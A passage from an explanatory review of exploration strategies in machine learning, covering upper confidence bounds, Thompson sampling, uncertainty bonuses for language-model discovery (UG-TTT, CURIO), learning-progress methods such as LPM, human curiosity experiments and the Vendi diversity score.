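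Subtracting the average entropy steers the search away from noise. Houlsby and colleagues note that an older method, which uses only the entropy of the averaged prediction, keeps returning to noisy regions and to the boundary between classes.

The two kinds of uncertainty can still get mixed up in practice. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) reports this problem in BatchBALD, a popular extension that chooses many trials at once. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) point out in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* that the score can also favour data with little relevance to the predictions that matter.

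### Upper confidence bounds

A learner that has to earn reward while it gains knowledge must weigh uncertainty against expected reward. Suppose a player has three slot machines. The first has paid out 600 times in 1,000 plays, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in 5. Two wins in five plays are weak evidence, so the third machine may well be the best, but a greedy player would stay with the first forever.

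One solution is to rank each machine by an optimistic estimate of its payout rate, called an *upper confidence bound*. The player repeats three steps:

1. Calculate each machine's average payout so far.
2. Add a bonus of $\sqrt{2 \ln t / s}$, where $t$ is the total number of plays and $s$ is the number of plays on that machine.
3. Play the machine with the highest total and record the result.

After the 2,005 plays above, the totals are $0.60 + 0.12 = 0.72$ for the first machine, $0.40 + 0.12 = 0.52$ for the second and $0.40 + 1.74 = 2.14$ for the third. The player therefore tries the third machine. If it keeps paying out 40% of the time, its total drops below the first machine's after about 140 more plays.

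Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that this rule wastes few plays. If a machine's true payout rate is lower than the best one by $\Delta$, the expected number of times the rule plays it in $n$ plays is at most

$$\frac{8 \ln n}{\Delta^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}.$$

A worse machine can have the highest total only if one of the averages is far from the truth or the machine's bonus is more than half of $\Delta$. Large errors in the averages become very rare as play goes on, and the bonus falls to half of $\Delta$ once the machine has been played $8 \ln n / \Delta^2$ times. With $\Delta = 0.2$, the rule plays the worse machine at most about 2,770 times in a million plays. A machine's bonus shrinks each time it is played, even if its payouts are erratic, so randomness alone does not keep the player there.

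In the simulations by Auer and colleagues, however, a simpler rule usually did best. It played a random machine with a probability that fell over time and otherwise played the machine with the highest average reward so far. But the rule needed careful tuning for each problem, and its performance dropped quickly when it was poorly tuned.

Separate machines reveal nothing about one another. In most searches outside the training data there are far too many candidates to try each one, so the learner has to generalise from those it has tried. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, did this with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs tend to have similar values. It gives every input $x$ a predicted value $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$, and the next trial is the input with the highest

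$$\mu(x) + \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x),$$

where $\beta$ sets how optimistic the search is. If $\sqrt{\beta}$ is 2, an input with a prediction of 5 and an uncertainty of 3 scores 11, and beats one with a prediction of 8 and an uncertainty of 1, which scores 10.

Srinivas and colleagues explain that choosing inputs by uncertainty alone is a poor way to find the best one, because the learner searches everywhere, including places where the function is almost certainly low. In a Gaussian process, the uncertainty does not depend on the measured values, so the learner would try the same inputs whatever it found.

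They also proved a bound on the combined rule's *regret*, the total amount by which its $T$ trials fall short of the best possible value. Apart from logarithmic factors, regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T\beta\gamma_T}$, where $\gamma_T$ is the most information that $T$ observations can give about the function. For very smooth functions, $\gamma_T$ grows only as a power of $\log T$, so the average shortfall per trial goes to zero. Smoothness is again an assumption about structure. A Bayesian searcher still needs such assumptions, but uses them to choose the next trial, whose outcome can then correct the predictions.

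### Thompson sampling

*Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933, uses random draws instead of a bonus. With the same three slot machines, the player repeats these steps:

1. Draw one plausible payout rate for each machine from the player's current beliefs.
2. Play the machine with the highest draw.
3. Use the result to update the beliefs about that machine.

Suppose the player initially considered every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. The draws for the first two machines will almost always be within a few percentage points of 60% and 40%, but those for the third will vary widely. If the draws are 61%, 39% and 35%, the player chooses the first machine. If the next draws are 59%, 41% and 68%, the player chooses the third.

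*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses these payout records as an example, with chances of about 82%, 0% and 18% of choosing the three machines. Each figure is also the probability that the machine is the best, given the evidence so far. One more loss on the third machine would lower its chance to about 10%, and one more win would raise it to about 29%. A player who explored by picking machines at random would try the second as often as the third, although the second is almost certainly not the best.

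Russo and colleagues stress that the player draws a payout rate, not an individual outcome. The player's beliefs about a fair coin's rate of heads narrow as the tosses accumulate, so the drawn rates settle near 50% even though the tosses remain random.

One rule explores by optimism and the other by chance, but they have similar guarantees. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) cites a proof that their regret has the same order of growth if the unknown function comes from the assumed Gaussian process.

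### Uncertainty many steps away

A slot machine pays out at once, but a robot may have to cross several familiar rooms, learning nothing on the way, to reach an unfamiliar one. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, a *value function* handles such delays by estimating the total future reward that follows an action, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The same calculation works for uncertainty. If the weight falls by 1% with every step, an uncertainty of 1 in a room twenty steps away adds 0.82 to the value of setting off towards it.

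In *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025) trained an ensemble of value functions for many possible tasks. They sent a simulated robot where the value functions disagreed most, and in several environments this method needed less data than other exploration methods.

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) found that such estimates were often unreliable and introduced an algorithm, DEVOTE, to fix three problems.

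One problem is that estimated uncertainty can vanish where there are no data. DEVOTE starts with a set of fixed random functions $g$ and trains a network $c$ to cancel them at the states and actions the agent has visited. The remainder $|g + c|$, which serves as the uncertainty estimate, is then small there and larger where $c$ had no training data. An earlier design used ordinary neural networks for the random functions, and its estimate also vanished in the gaps between clusters of data. Diaz-Bone and colleagues built the functions from random cosine waves instead, which preserved the uncertainty in the gaps and made it grow with distance from the data.

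Another problem arises when the agent adds up uncertainty along a path. With the usual training method, the random functions leak into the estimate of reward as noise. DEVOTE therefore learns the expected reward $b$ and the future uncertainty $r$ separately, and the agent explores by choosing actions with a high value of

$$b + \beta\left(|g + c| + r\right),$$

averaged over the random functions. This amounts to an upper confidence bound for a whole sequence of actions. Finally, the most rewarding places to explore keep changing as the agent learns, and neural networks gradually lose their ability to adapt. DEVOTE regularly moves some of the weights partway towards new random values, which restores it.

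Diaz-Bone and colleagues ran five tests, each with five random seeds. In three tests, which had no reward, they measured how much of the environment the agent reached. DEVOTE covered more than every rival in a spiral maze and with a simulated cheetah, and equalled the best rival on a grid that requires a long run of correct moves. A version of Thompson sampling did well in the spiral maze but helped little elsewhere. The other two tests had an easy reward that could keep the agent from reaching the real goal, and DEVOTE earned the highest return in both. When the researchers removed parts of the algorithm, the resets mattered most in the spiral maze, while the cosine functions and the handling of future uncertainty mattered more for the cheetah.

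DEVOTE assumes that inputs with similar numerical values are alike in ways that matter. This assumption suits the positions and velocities in these tests, but it would make each frame of television static look new, because two random frames differ in about half their pixels. Diaz-Bone and colleagues acknowledge that their smoothness assumptions may be too simple for images, and they do not guarantee that the estimated uncertainty is accurate.

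### Five adapters on one language model

Language models can also search for new mathematical constructions by writing programs that a checker scores. TTT-Discover trains the model on its own attempts while it works on a problem, which can lead the model to repeat whatever already scores well. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (Riaz, Umer and colleagues, 2026) introduces UG-TTT, which adds a bonus for disagreement to TTT-Discover.

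They froze a language model with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B, and attached five low-rank adapters, small sets of trainable weights that modify the frozen ones. The adapters serve as an ensemble without the cost of five full models. Each training step has five parts:

1. The adapters take turns to write a group of eight attempts at improving an earlier solution, and the checker scores each attempt.
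2. All five adapters process every attempt. At each token, which is a word or part of a word, each adapter gives probabilities for what comes next, and the mutual-information score measures how much they disagree.
3. Since most tokens in a program are routine, such as brackets, the method averages only the highest 7% of these scores to get a single number for the attempt.
4. It converts this number into $\tilde{U}_i$, the number of standard deviations above or below the group's average, and adds a bonus to the *advantage* $A_i$, which measures how well attempt $i$ did compared with the rest of its group:

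$$A_i^{\text{shaped}} = A_i + \gamma\,\overline{|A|}\,\tilde{U}_i.$$

5. Every adapter then trains on all eight attempts, which makes those with a high advantage more likely in future.

Here $\overline{|A|}$ is the average size of the advantages in the group. The weight $\gamma$ rises as the scores in a group become more alike, up to a maximum of 1, because that is when the model tends to settle on one kind of solution. If $\gamma$ is 0.2 and $\overline{|A|}$ is 0.5, an attempt whose disagreement is 1.5 standard deviations above average gets a bonus of 0.15.

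All five adapters train on the same attempts, so they tend to become identical, and the bonus then disappears. In early runs this happened within two or three epochs (rounds of training). Furutanpey and Dustdar saw a similar collapse in an ensemble of value functions, where disagreement fell to about $10^{-7}$, and they used a bonus based on visit counts instead.

UG-TTT prevents the collapse with a regulariser, an extra term in the training objective. The regulariser stacks the matrices that determine which input directions each adapter responds to and rewards a high sum of the stack's singular values (its *nuclear norm*). For example, if two adapters have one direction each, both of length 1, the singular values are $\sqrt{2}$ and 0 (sum 1.41) when the directions are the same, and 1 and 1 (sum 2) when they are perpendicular. For adapters of fixed size, the sum is always highest when they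 respond to mutually perpendicular sets of directions.

Riaz and colleagues tested the method on four mathematical problems. Two concern autocorrelation inequalities, which limit how a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself. The third is to pack 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii, and the fourth is a problem by Paul Erdős about the overlap between two sets of numbers. Higher scores are better on all four. The table also shows the variety of correct programs in the last epoch, measured as the entropy of their algorithm types. One bit corresponds to two equally common types.

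| Problem | Best score, baseline | Best score, UG-TTT | Variety, baseline | Variety, UG-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation problem | 0.6381 | 0.6406 | 0.70 bits | 1.71 bits |
| Second autocorrelation problem | 0.8532 | 0.8563 | 0.50 bits | 1.12 bits |
| Circle packing | 2.6302 | 2.6359 | 0.70 bits | 1.23 bits |
| Erdős overlap problem | 2.6174 | 2.6167 | 0.67 bits | 1.62 bits |

UG-TTT scored 0.2% to 0.4% better than the baseline on three problems. The difference in variety was much larger. By the end, a single type of algorithm accounted for 82% to 93% of the baseline's correct programs. On the first autocorrelation problem, 18 of UG-TTT's 30 best programs used a scaling rule that appeared in only one of the baseline's 30 best. Variety did not always lead to a better score, though. On the Erdős problem, UG-TTT found a way of starting from sine waves that the baseline never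 tried, but its best score was slightly worse.

The runs were small, with 384 attempts per problem on one graphics card and a single random seed, so gains of this size could be luck. The gain on the second autocorrelation problem also depended on Riaz and colleagues turning off a setting that ended the model's reasoning early when disagreement was low. UG-TTT used this setting on two problems, but on this one it lowered the best score to 0.8415, below the baseline.

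One experiment removed the regulariser on the circle-packing problem to see which part of the method mattered. Average disagreement fell from 0.022 to 0.0000066, and the best score fell to 2.6302, the same as the baseline. This shows that the adapters need the regulariser to keep disagreeing, but not that the bonus helps, because no run kept the regulariser and removed the bonus. Keeping the adapters apart could by itself have produced more varied programs. The comparison is also hard to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about whether the circle-packing baseline has one adapter or five.

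UG-TTT treats its adapters as samples from the models that are plausible given the data. But the regulariser pushes them apart regardless of the data, so some of their disagreement may not reflect a lack of knowledge. Whether ensembles in general reliably disagree in unfamiliar regions needs to be tested separately.

### Prediction errors inside a language model

Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CURIO*, also added an exploration bonus to TTT-Discover, but based it on prediction error instead of disagreement. As a language model writes, it represents the text so far as a list of numbers called a hidden state. CURIO trains a small network, which Feng and colleagues call a world model, to predict the next hidden state from the current one and the token that the language model has just chosen. For an encoder $\phi$ and a predictor $f$, the error at step $t$ is

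$$e_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \phi(s_{t+1}) - f(\phi(s_t), a_t) \right\rVert,$$

where $s_t$ is the hidden state and $a_t$ represents the token. CURIO rescales the errors over each epoch so that larger ones give a higher bonus, and applies the bonus only where the language model chose a token other than its most likely one. The weight of the bonus falls as training goes on.

The tests of CURIO were much larger than those of UG-TTT. They covered six mathematical problems and a biology task, which was to remove noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells. Each run had a budget of 25,600 attempts. Feng and colleagues used models with 8, 14 and 235 billion parameters and averaged three runs. At every size, CURIO did better than TTT-Discover on five of the mathematical problems and tied on circle packing, where both matched the best known result. The largest gain came on a problem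 about Hadamard matrices, square arrays of 1s and −1s with mutually perpendicular rows, where the biggest model's score rose from 0.785 to 0.928. Most other mathematical gains were small. For example, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on the second autocorrelation problem rose from 0.9463 to 0.9481.

The larger budget made more difference than UG-TTT's bonus. With that budget and a model of the same size, plain TTT-Discover reached the equivalent of 0.664 on the first autocorrelation problem and 0.946 on the second, while UG-TTT reached 0.641 and 0.856 in its short runs.

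CURIO is based on the assumption that a transition is worth exploring if its world model predicts it badly. This kind of signal leads an agent to the noisy television. A language model's hidden states contain no static from outside, but each one depends on all the text so far, while the world model receives only the latest hidden state and token. Some of its errors may therefore be impossible to remove, like those of a learner trying to read an encrypted message without the key. Feng and colleagues caution that a high error does not prove that an idea is new or will lead to an improvement, and that the error also depends on the size of the world model and on changes in the language model. The encoder could also learn to give every hidden state the same code, which would make prediction perfect and remove any useful signal.

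CURIO's programs were generally more varied in length, number of lines and characters used, but programs can differ in all three and still express the same idea. Feng and colleagues also chose the bonus weight for most tasks by comparing results on those same tasks. The highest weight they tried did worse than no bonus on some of those tasks.

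## The view that search should follow learning progress

High prediction error, which CURIO rewards, shows that a model is wrong about something but not whether more data would correct it. Advocates of learning progress instead have the learner try something, train on the result and measure how far its error has fallen. They think the learner should stay where its error is falling fast and move on once the error stops falling. It would soon give up on the fair coin, look into the sealed box only once, and stay with the bent coin until it learned almost nothing from further tosses.

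### From error to improvement

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, found two faults in his earlier idea of rewarding prediction error. The agent would concentrate on whatever was inherently unpredictable, and it had no way to learn easy subjects before hard ones. He proposed that the agent learn how much each action is likely to improve its model of the world, and favour the actions expected to improve it most.

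His system had four networks. One, the world model, predicted the environment's reactions, and a second, the confidence network, learned how large the world model's errors usually were. The other two estimated the long-term reward of each action and chose what to do. The agent's reward was the change, after each observation, in the world model's estimated reliability. In a simulated world with 100 states, where some reactions were random, the error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. The experiment did not include an agent rewarded for prediction error, so it cannot show how much it helped to reward the change in reliability instead.

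In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber restated the idea in terms of data compression. Any regularity in a learner's past observations allows a shorter description of them. If $L_{\text{old}}(h)$ and $L_{\text{new}}(h)$ are the numbers of bits that the learner needs to store its history $h$ before and after it improves its compression method, the reward is

$$L_{\text{old}}(h) - L_{\text{new}}(h).$$

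Suppose a learner's history is 1,000 bits that alternate between 0 and 1. Until it notices the pattern, the learner stores all 1,000. If it then finds a rule that takes 30 bits to write down, its reward is the 970 bits it saves, and the sequence offers no further reward. A thousand coin flips take about 1,000 bits to store however long the learner studies them, so they offer it almost no reward.

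The reward depends on which patterns the learner can find. Schmidhuber's example is the decimal expansion of $\pi$, which a short program can produce but which looks random to a learner that only counts how often digits occur. No general method finds the shortest description of a given history, and testing a compressor on the whole history after every change takes a lot of computation. Schmidhuber left open how to measure progress accurately with little computation.

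He also described a 1995 version that rewards the learner according to how far an observation shifts its beliefs. This is close to the mutual-information score that guides Bayesian search, except that the learner measures the shift after the trial instead of estimating it beforehand.

### A robot that moves on to harder things

In *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity*, Oudeyer and Kaplan first defined progress simply as the drop in a robot's average prediction error between one stretch of time and the next. They found that a robot can easily score high on this measure without learning anything, by alternating between unpredictable and predictable behavior. If its error is 0.8 while it bumps into walls at random and 0.1 while it stands still in front of one, it appears to make progress of 0.7 every time it stops.

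The solution was to compare each situation only with similar ones. The robot starts with a single predictor for everything. When a predictor has collected 250 examples, the program splits it in two so that the outcomes within each part are as similar as possible. The program records each predictor's errors separately and measures its progress as the fall in its average error over its last 150 predictions. The robot usually chooses the action with the highest expected progress, but it acts at random one time in ten.

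They tested this on a simulated robot that shared a room with a toy and tried to predict how far away the toy would be. The robot could drive and make sounds. Low sounds made the toy move at random, middle ones made it stop, and high ones made it jump to the robot. The robot was not given these rules. It first spent most of its time on high sounds, where the distance was easy to predict because it was always about zero. When its predictions there stopped improving, it switched to middle sounds, where the distance depended on how it drove. It spent little time on low sounds throughout. Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues later tried the method on a real robot in *The Playground Experiment*.

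### Agents with a remote control

Prediction error remained popular because it is easy to calculate, and researchers tried to make it robust to noise. In one approach, a network selects features of the next observation that reflect what the agent can influence, and the agent predicts only those. It therefore ignores leaves blowing in the wind. But when Burda and colleagues gave such an agent a remote control for a noisy television, the static became something the agent could influence.

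In 2018 Burda and co-workers introduced another approach, *random network distillation*. It uses two networks. The first, $f$, has random weights that never change, and turns each observation $s$ into a list of numbers. The second, $\hat f$, trains to reproduce those numbers for the observations that the agent has seen. The exploration bonus is the remaining difference,

$$\lVert \hat f(s) - f(s) \rVert^2,$$

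which is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as they become familiar. Nothing has to predict what comes next, so a television that switches at random between two pictures soon stops earning a bonus. But static can keep earning one, because almost every frame is new.

In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) tested both approaches on Super Mario and Space Invaders, with and without an added action that replaced the next frame with random photographs. Both did better than plain pixel prediction without the action, but became trapped when it was available.

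They also found a trap that nobody had built in the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks, which move to random places whenever the car leaves a maze and comes back. An agent rewarded for prediction error repeatedly drove in and out while dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither the explosions nor the banks' new positions. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it covered less and less of the maze, so the score was a misleading measure of its exploration.

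### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues proposed to keep prediction error as the reward and subtract the part that comes from randomness. Their network has two outputs for each part of the next observation, a prediction $\hat s_j$ and an estimate $\hat\sigma_j^2$ of how much the truth will vary around it. For an observation with $D$ parts, the reward is

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\left[(s_j - \hat s_j)^2 - \eta\,\hat\sigma_j^2\right],$$

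where $\eta$ sets how much noise to subtract. If each pixel of static is 0 or 1, its squared error stays at 0.25, like the fair coin's. Once the network has learned that the variance is also 0.25, the reward with $\eta = 1$ is zero.

In simulated buildings with four and six rooms, a noisy television greatly reduced the number of states that an ordinary prediction-error agent visited but had almost no effect on the new agent. The new agent also did much better than all the competing agents in the two games with random photographs. In Bank Heist, it explored more of the maze but scored lower.

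The weakness is the variance estimate. The network fits it to all of its errors, including those that further training would remove, so subtracting it can cancel the reward for something the agent could still learn. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee a clean separation between reducible and irreducible error, and that the estimate may be unreliable far from the data, where an explorer needs it.

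### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues avoid estimating the noise. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), compares a model's current error with the error that its previous version would probably have made. It needs two networks. The *dynamics model* predicts the next observation from the current observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$, and the *error model* $g$ predicts how wrong the dynamics model was before its latest update. The agent repeats these steps:

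1. It takes an action, observes the result and calculates $\varepsilon_t$, the logarithm of the dynamics model's mean squared error.
2. It stores the observation in one memory and the error in another, which holds only recent errors.
3. It calculates the exploration bonus, $r_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \varepsilon_t$, adds a multiple of it to any reward from the task itself, and adjusts its behaviour.
4. At regular intervals, it trains the dynamics model on the stored observations and the error model on the stored errors. Those errors came from the old dynamics model, so the error model now describes the version that training has just replaced.

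If the old version's mean squared error in some situation was typically 0.04 and the new version's is 0.02, the bonus is $\ln 0.04 - \ln 0.02 = 0.69$. A fall from 0.4 to 0.2 gives the same bonus. Once both versions predict 0.5 for every pixel of static, both have an error of 0.25, so the bonus is zero.

Hou and colleagues also relate this bonus to information gain. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of the dynamics model and $D$ for a set of new data. They assume that the probability of the data depends on the parameters only through the mean squared error:

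$$\log p(D \mid \theta) = -c \log \text{MSE}(\theta) + \text{constant}, \qquad c > 0.$$

This holds, for example, if the noise in each observation is independent and normally distributed with a variance equal to the model's mean squared error. In the theorem, the bonus is the average of $\log \text{MSE}(\theta)$ over the learner's beliefs before the data, minus its value for a model $\theta_D$ fitted to the data. Then

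$$r \ge \frac{1}{c}\,\text{IG},$$

where IG is the information gain, the distance between the learner's beliefs before and after the data.

The proof starts from the assumption, which implies that $c$ times the bonus equals $\log p(D \mid \theta_D)$ minus the average of $\log p(D \mid \theta)$ under the earlier beliefs. The first term is at least the average of $\log p(D \mid \theta)$ under the later beliefs, because a best-fitting model does at least as well as the average one. The second term is at most $\log p(D)$, because an average of logarithms cannot exceed the logarithm of the average. The difference between these two bounds is exactly the information gain, so $c$ times the bonus is at least the information gain. Under a further condition, the bonus is zero only when the information gain is zero.

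Hou and colleagues call the bonus a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the theorem doesn't prove that the two always rise together. With $c = 1$ and two equally probable candidate models, one with ten times the error of the other, the bonus is 1.15 and the information gain is 0.39 nats. If the worse model instead starts with a probability of 10% and has a million times the error, the bonus rises to 1.38 while the information gain falls to 0.11 nats. The theorem also measures both errors on the data that $\theta_D$ was fitted to, whereas the algorithm measures the current error on an observation that the model has not yet trained on. The theorem shows why the bonus is sensible, but most of the evidence for LPM comes from the experiments.

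### How well it worked

The first experiment used pairs of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 was always followed by the same image, while an image of a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's bonus fell to zero for both kinds of pair after about 150 training steps. The noise-subtracting method's bonus took about 400 steps to do so and was higher for the random pairs until then. A third method, EDT, rewards observations that are far from those in the agent's memory, and its bonus stayed higher for the random pairs throughout.

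The second was a three-room maze with 2,176 positions, which agents explored without task reward. LPM visited 1,434 positions when one wall showed static and 1,340 when an idle action brought up a random photograph, in both cases more than any rival. Without noise, EDT visited the most positions, 1,276. Averaged over the three conditions, LPM visited 1,348 positions, 7.6% more than the next-best method.

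A third test, with a car in a valley, shows a possible downside of protection from noise more clearly. The noisy version had an extra action that froze the car and returned random numbers.

| Method | Share of states visited, no noise | Share of states visited, with noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
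| Noise subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error on features the agent can influence | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise reduced LPM's exploration the least, but three of these other methods explored more than LPM when there was no noise. LPM's lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is also smaller than the variation between LPM's five runs.

LPM had the best score in four of six cases across three Atari games, each tested with and without an action that showed random photographs. Adding this noise lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in UpNDown, and raised it by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. The method that did best on ordinary Space Invaders scored nothing on the noisy version. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are extremely rare, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed about 50 million. These results make a good case for LPM where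 an agent is likely to meet noise, but a much weaker one elsewhere.

### Novel and learnable

The same idea can be used to judge a whole system instead of guiding a single learner. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended to an observer if its products are both novel and learnable. The observer uses a model to predict these products. Let $\ell(t, T)$ be the model's expected error on the $T$-th product after it has been trained on the first $t$.

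- *Novelty* means that for a fixed $t$, the error keeps growing as $T$ increases: however far ahead one looks, some later product is harder to predict.
- *Learnability* means that for a fixed $T$, the error falls as $t$ increases, so that studying more of the earlier products makes the later one easier to predict.

A good mathematics course roughly satisfies both while it lasts. A student who has finished chapter 3 finds chapter 10 more mysterious than chapter 5, and reading chapters 4 to 9 makes chapter 10 less mysterious.

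Once an observer knows the odds for each pixel of static, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so static is not novel in this sense. It is not learnable either, because watching more frames does not reduce the prediction error. A film on a loop also lacks novelty, because once the observer knows it by heart, no later scene is harder to predict.

The definition depends on the observer. For example, the digits of $\pi$ look like noise to someone who only counts how often each digit occurs, but someone with a program that generates them can predict every one.

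### How people explore

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 382 people played a game of guessing what food cartoon monsters liked. Three of the four monster families followed rules of increasing difficulty, and the fourth chose its food at random. After some practice on each family, participants had 250 turns to use as they wished. Half knew that a test would follow and were told to learn as much as possible.

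The researchers then modelled each person's choices using the share of correct guesses over the last 15 turns with a family and the change in that share between the earlier and later part of those turns. A model with both quantities fitted the choices of 71% of the instructed group and 74% of the others better than a model with either alone. Among people who preferred challenges, 64% of those who mainly followed progress mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly followed their error rate. The researchers did not assign these strategies, so some of the difference may arise because good learners have more progress to follow.

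People who were told to learn spent more of their turns on the random family (37%) than people who were given no such goal (23%). Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, found that the 102 four-year-olds they studied preferred games that offered more learning progress, but also preferred games that were new to them.

*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that novelty had the stronger influence. The researchers asked 57 people to find a cash prize five times by moving through a network of images. People kept returning to a part of the network with 50 images, where most moves led to another of the 50 at random. Those who had found the smallest prize, two Swiss francs, and knew that larger ones existed did not search any less as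 the experiment went on. Even some who had found the largest prize went back to the random part. Most people had learned the way to the prize, so confusion does not explain this.

A model that rewarded seeing rarely visited images predicted these choices better than models that rewarded surprise or information gain. Modirshanechi and colleagues expect the same result for any signal that tracks improvement in a person's model of the world and fades with experience, which would include learning progress. They caution that their model has about 30 parameters and summarises behaviour without necessarily describing how people think. Each move in the random region brought up a distinct picture, unlike television static, and for most participants a better prize might have been hidden there.

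A third experiment found that people sometimes avoid what they know least about. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, 194 people drew cards to learn which of two decks on each of four tables held more cards of a given colour. On each turn they chose between two tables. They usually took the one they were less sure about, but preferred the one they knew better when their combined uncertainty was above 1.28 nats. This happened on about a fifth of turns, when they knew almost nothing about either table (complete ignorance would be 1.39 nats). The researchers attribute this to people saving mental effort. The result also fits a learner with limited memory who makes faster progress by staying with one subject, although the study did not test this.

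Taken together, the experiments show that people notice their own progress and use it, but not that it is the main thing they follow.

### Objections

The most obvious objection is that a learner can detect progress only after it has collected the data, and detecting progress can take more data than making it. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. Between the 10th toss and the 100th, the expected squared error of a learner's best guess falls from about 0.226 to 0.212. But the squared error on any one toss is close to either 0.09 or 0.49. To be reasonably sure of such a small fall, a learner that tested its old and new guesses on separate tosses would need about 1,400 tosses for each guess.

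Defenders reply that a learner can predict progress from experience with similar things. Schmidhuber's *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (2010) describes an imaginary world where every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box contains noise. After opening a few of each, an agent can go straight to the next red box without having seen inside it, because colour reliably shows which boxes are learnable. In an unfamiliar region, the agent has to assume that such signs still hold, much as a model has to assume some structure to extrapolate.

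A learner also makes no progress at first on some subjects. If it studies the digits of $\pi$, it gains nothing until it finds the right program, and a learner that follows progress will have left by then. Random actions, like the one in ten that Oudeyer and Kaplan's robot takes, give it a chance to return. Starting with easy subjects may teach the learner the skills it needs for a hard one. Neither guarantees that it will stay long enough to get past a plateau.

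Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that when a familiar task suddenly changes, errors rise and progress becomes negative, so the learner avoids the task just when there is something new to learn. They propose rewarding the size of the change in errors, whether errors rise or fall, and cite an experiment in which people's exploratory responses rose from 5% to 40% within a few trials of a sudden change in the task. However, this method also rewards some noise. If someone guesses at random between two foods, the success rates in the first seven and the next eight guesses will differ by about 20 percentage points on average. These differences would cancel out over time if their signs were kept, but their absolute values look like constant progress. Averaging over more trials reduces the problem but delays the detection of real changes.

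A learner can also make excellent progress on trivia, such as the number plates in a car park. Hou and colleagues add their bonus to the task's reward, which helps only when the task offers some reward to guide the search. Schmidhuber assumes that in realistic worlds a better explanation of the past can only help with later problems, and he admits that this ignores cases where curiosity does harm.

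## The view that diversity should be the objective

A search guided by learning progress can stop just before a breakthrough, and advocates of diversity think any search guided by early signs of success has the same weakness. They would reward a search based on how varied its discoveries are, because nobody knows beforehand which ones will matter.

### How common answers crowd out rare ones

In *AI for Scientific Discovery by Adji Bousso Dieng*, a short statement of her hopes for 2026, the computer scientist argues that the usual training objectives, which maximise accuracy or likelihood (the probability that a model gives to its training examples), pull models towards the most common kinds of example. Scientists who want a new protein or material are looking for something rare, and the common kinds mostly show them more of what they already know. She therefore wants diversity to become "a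 first-class objective".

Maximising likelihood trains a model to produce each kind of thing in proportion to its share of the data. If one kind of molecule makes up a millionth of the examples, a model that matches the data perfectly will produce it only about once in a million samples.

Average reward has a stronger effect. Suppose that method A solves 60% of problems, method B solves the other 40%, and a model cannot tell in advance which method a problem needs. Always using A gives the highest average success, but ten attempts solve no more problems than one. Choosing between A and B at random lowers the success rate of a single attempt to 50%, yet solves 99.9% of problems within ten attempts. The plain version of TTT-Discover similarly ended up writing mostly one type of algorithm.

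### The Vendi Score

Rewarding diversity requires a way to measure it. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) adapts a measure from ecology called the effective number of species, which is the exponential of the entropy of the species' shares. A forest with four equally common species has an effective number of 4, and a forest dominated by one species has an effective number close to 1.

Molecules and pictures do not come sorted into species, so the user supplies a similarity function instead. It gives 1 for identical items and, in the simplest case, 0 for completely different ones. For $n$ items, the similarities of all pairs form an $n \times n$ matrix $K$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$ are never negative and add up to 1, so they can play the part of the species' shares:

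$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right).$$

For two items with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$.

| Similarity of the two items | Eigenvalues | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |

The middle row comes from $\exp(0.9 \times 0.105 + 0.1 \times 2.303) = \exp(0.325)$. A set of 90 blue diamonds and 10 yellow squares, with no similarity between the two kinds, also scores 1.38.

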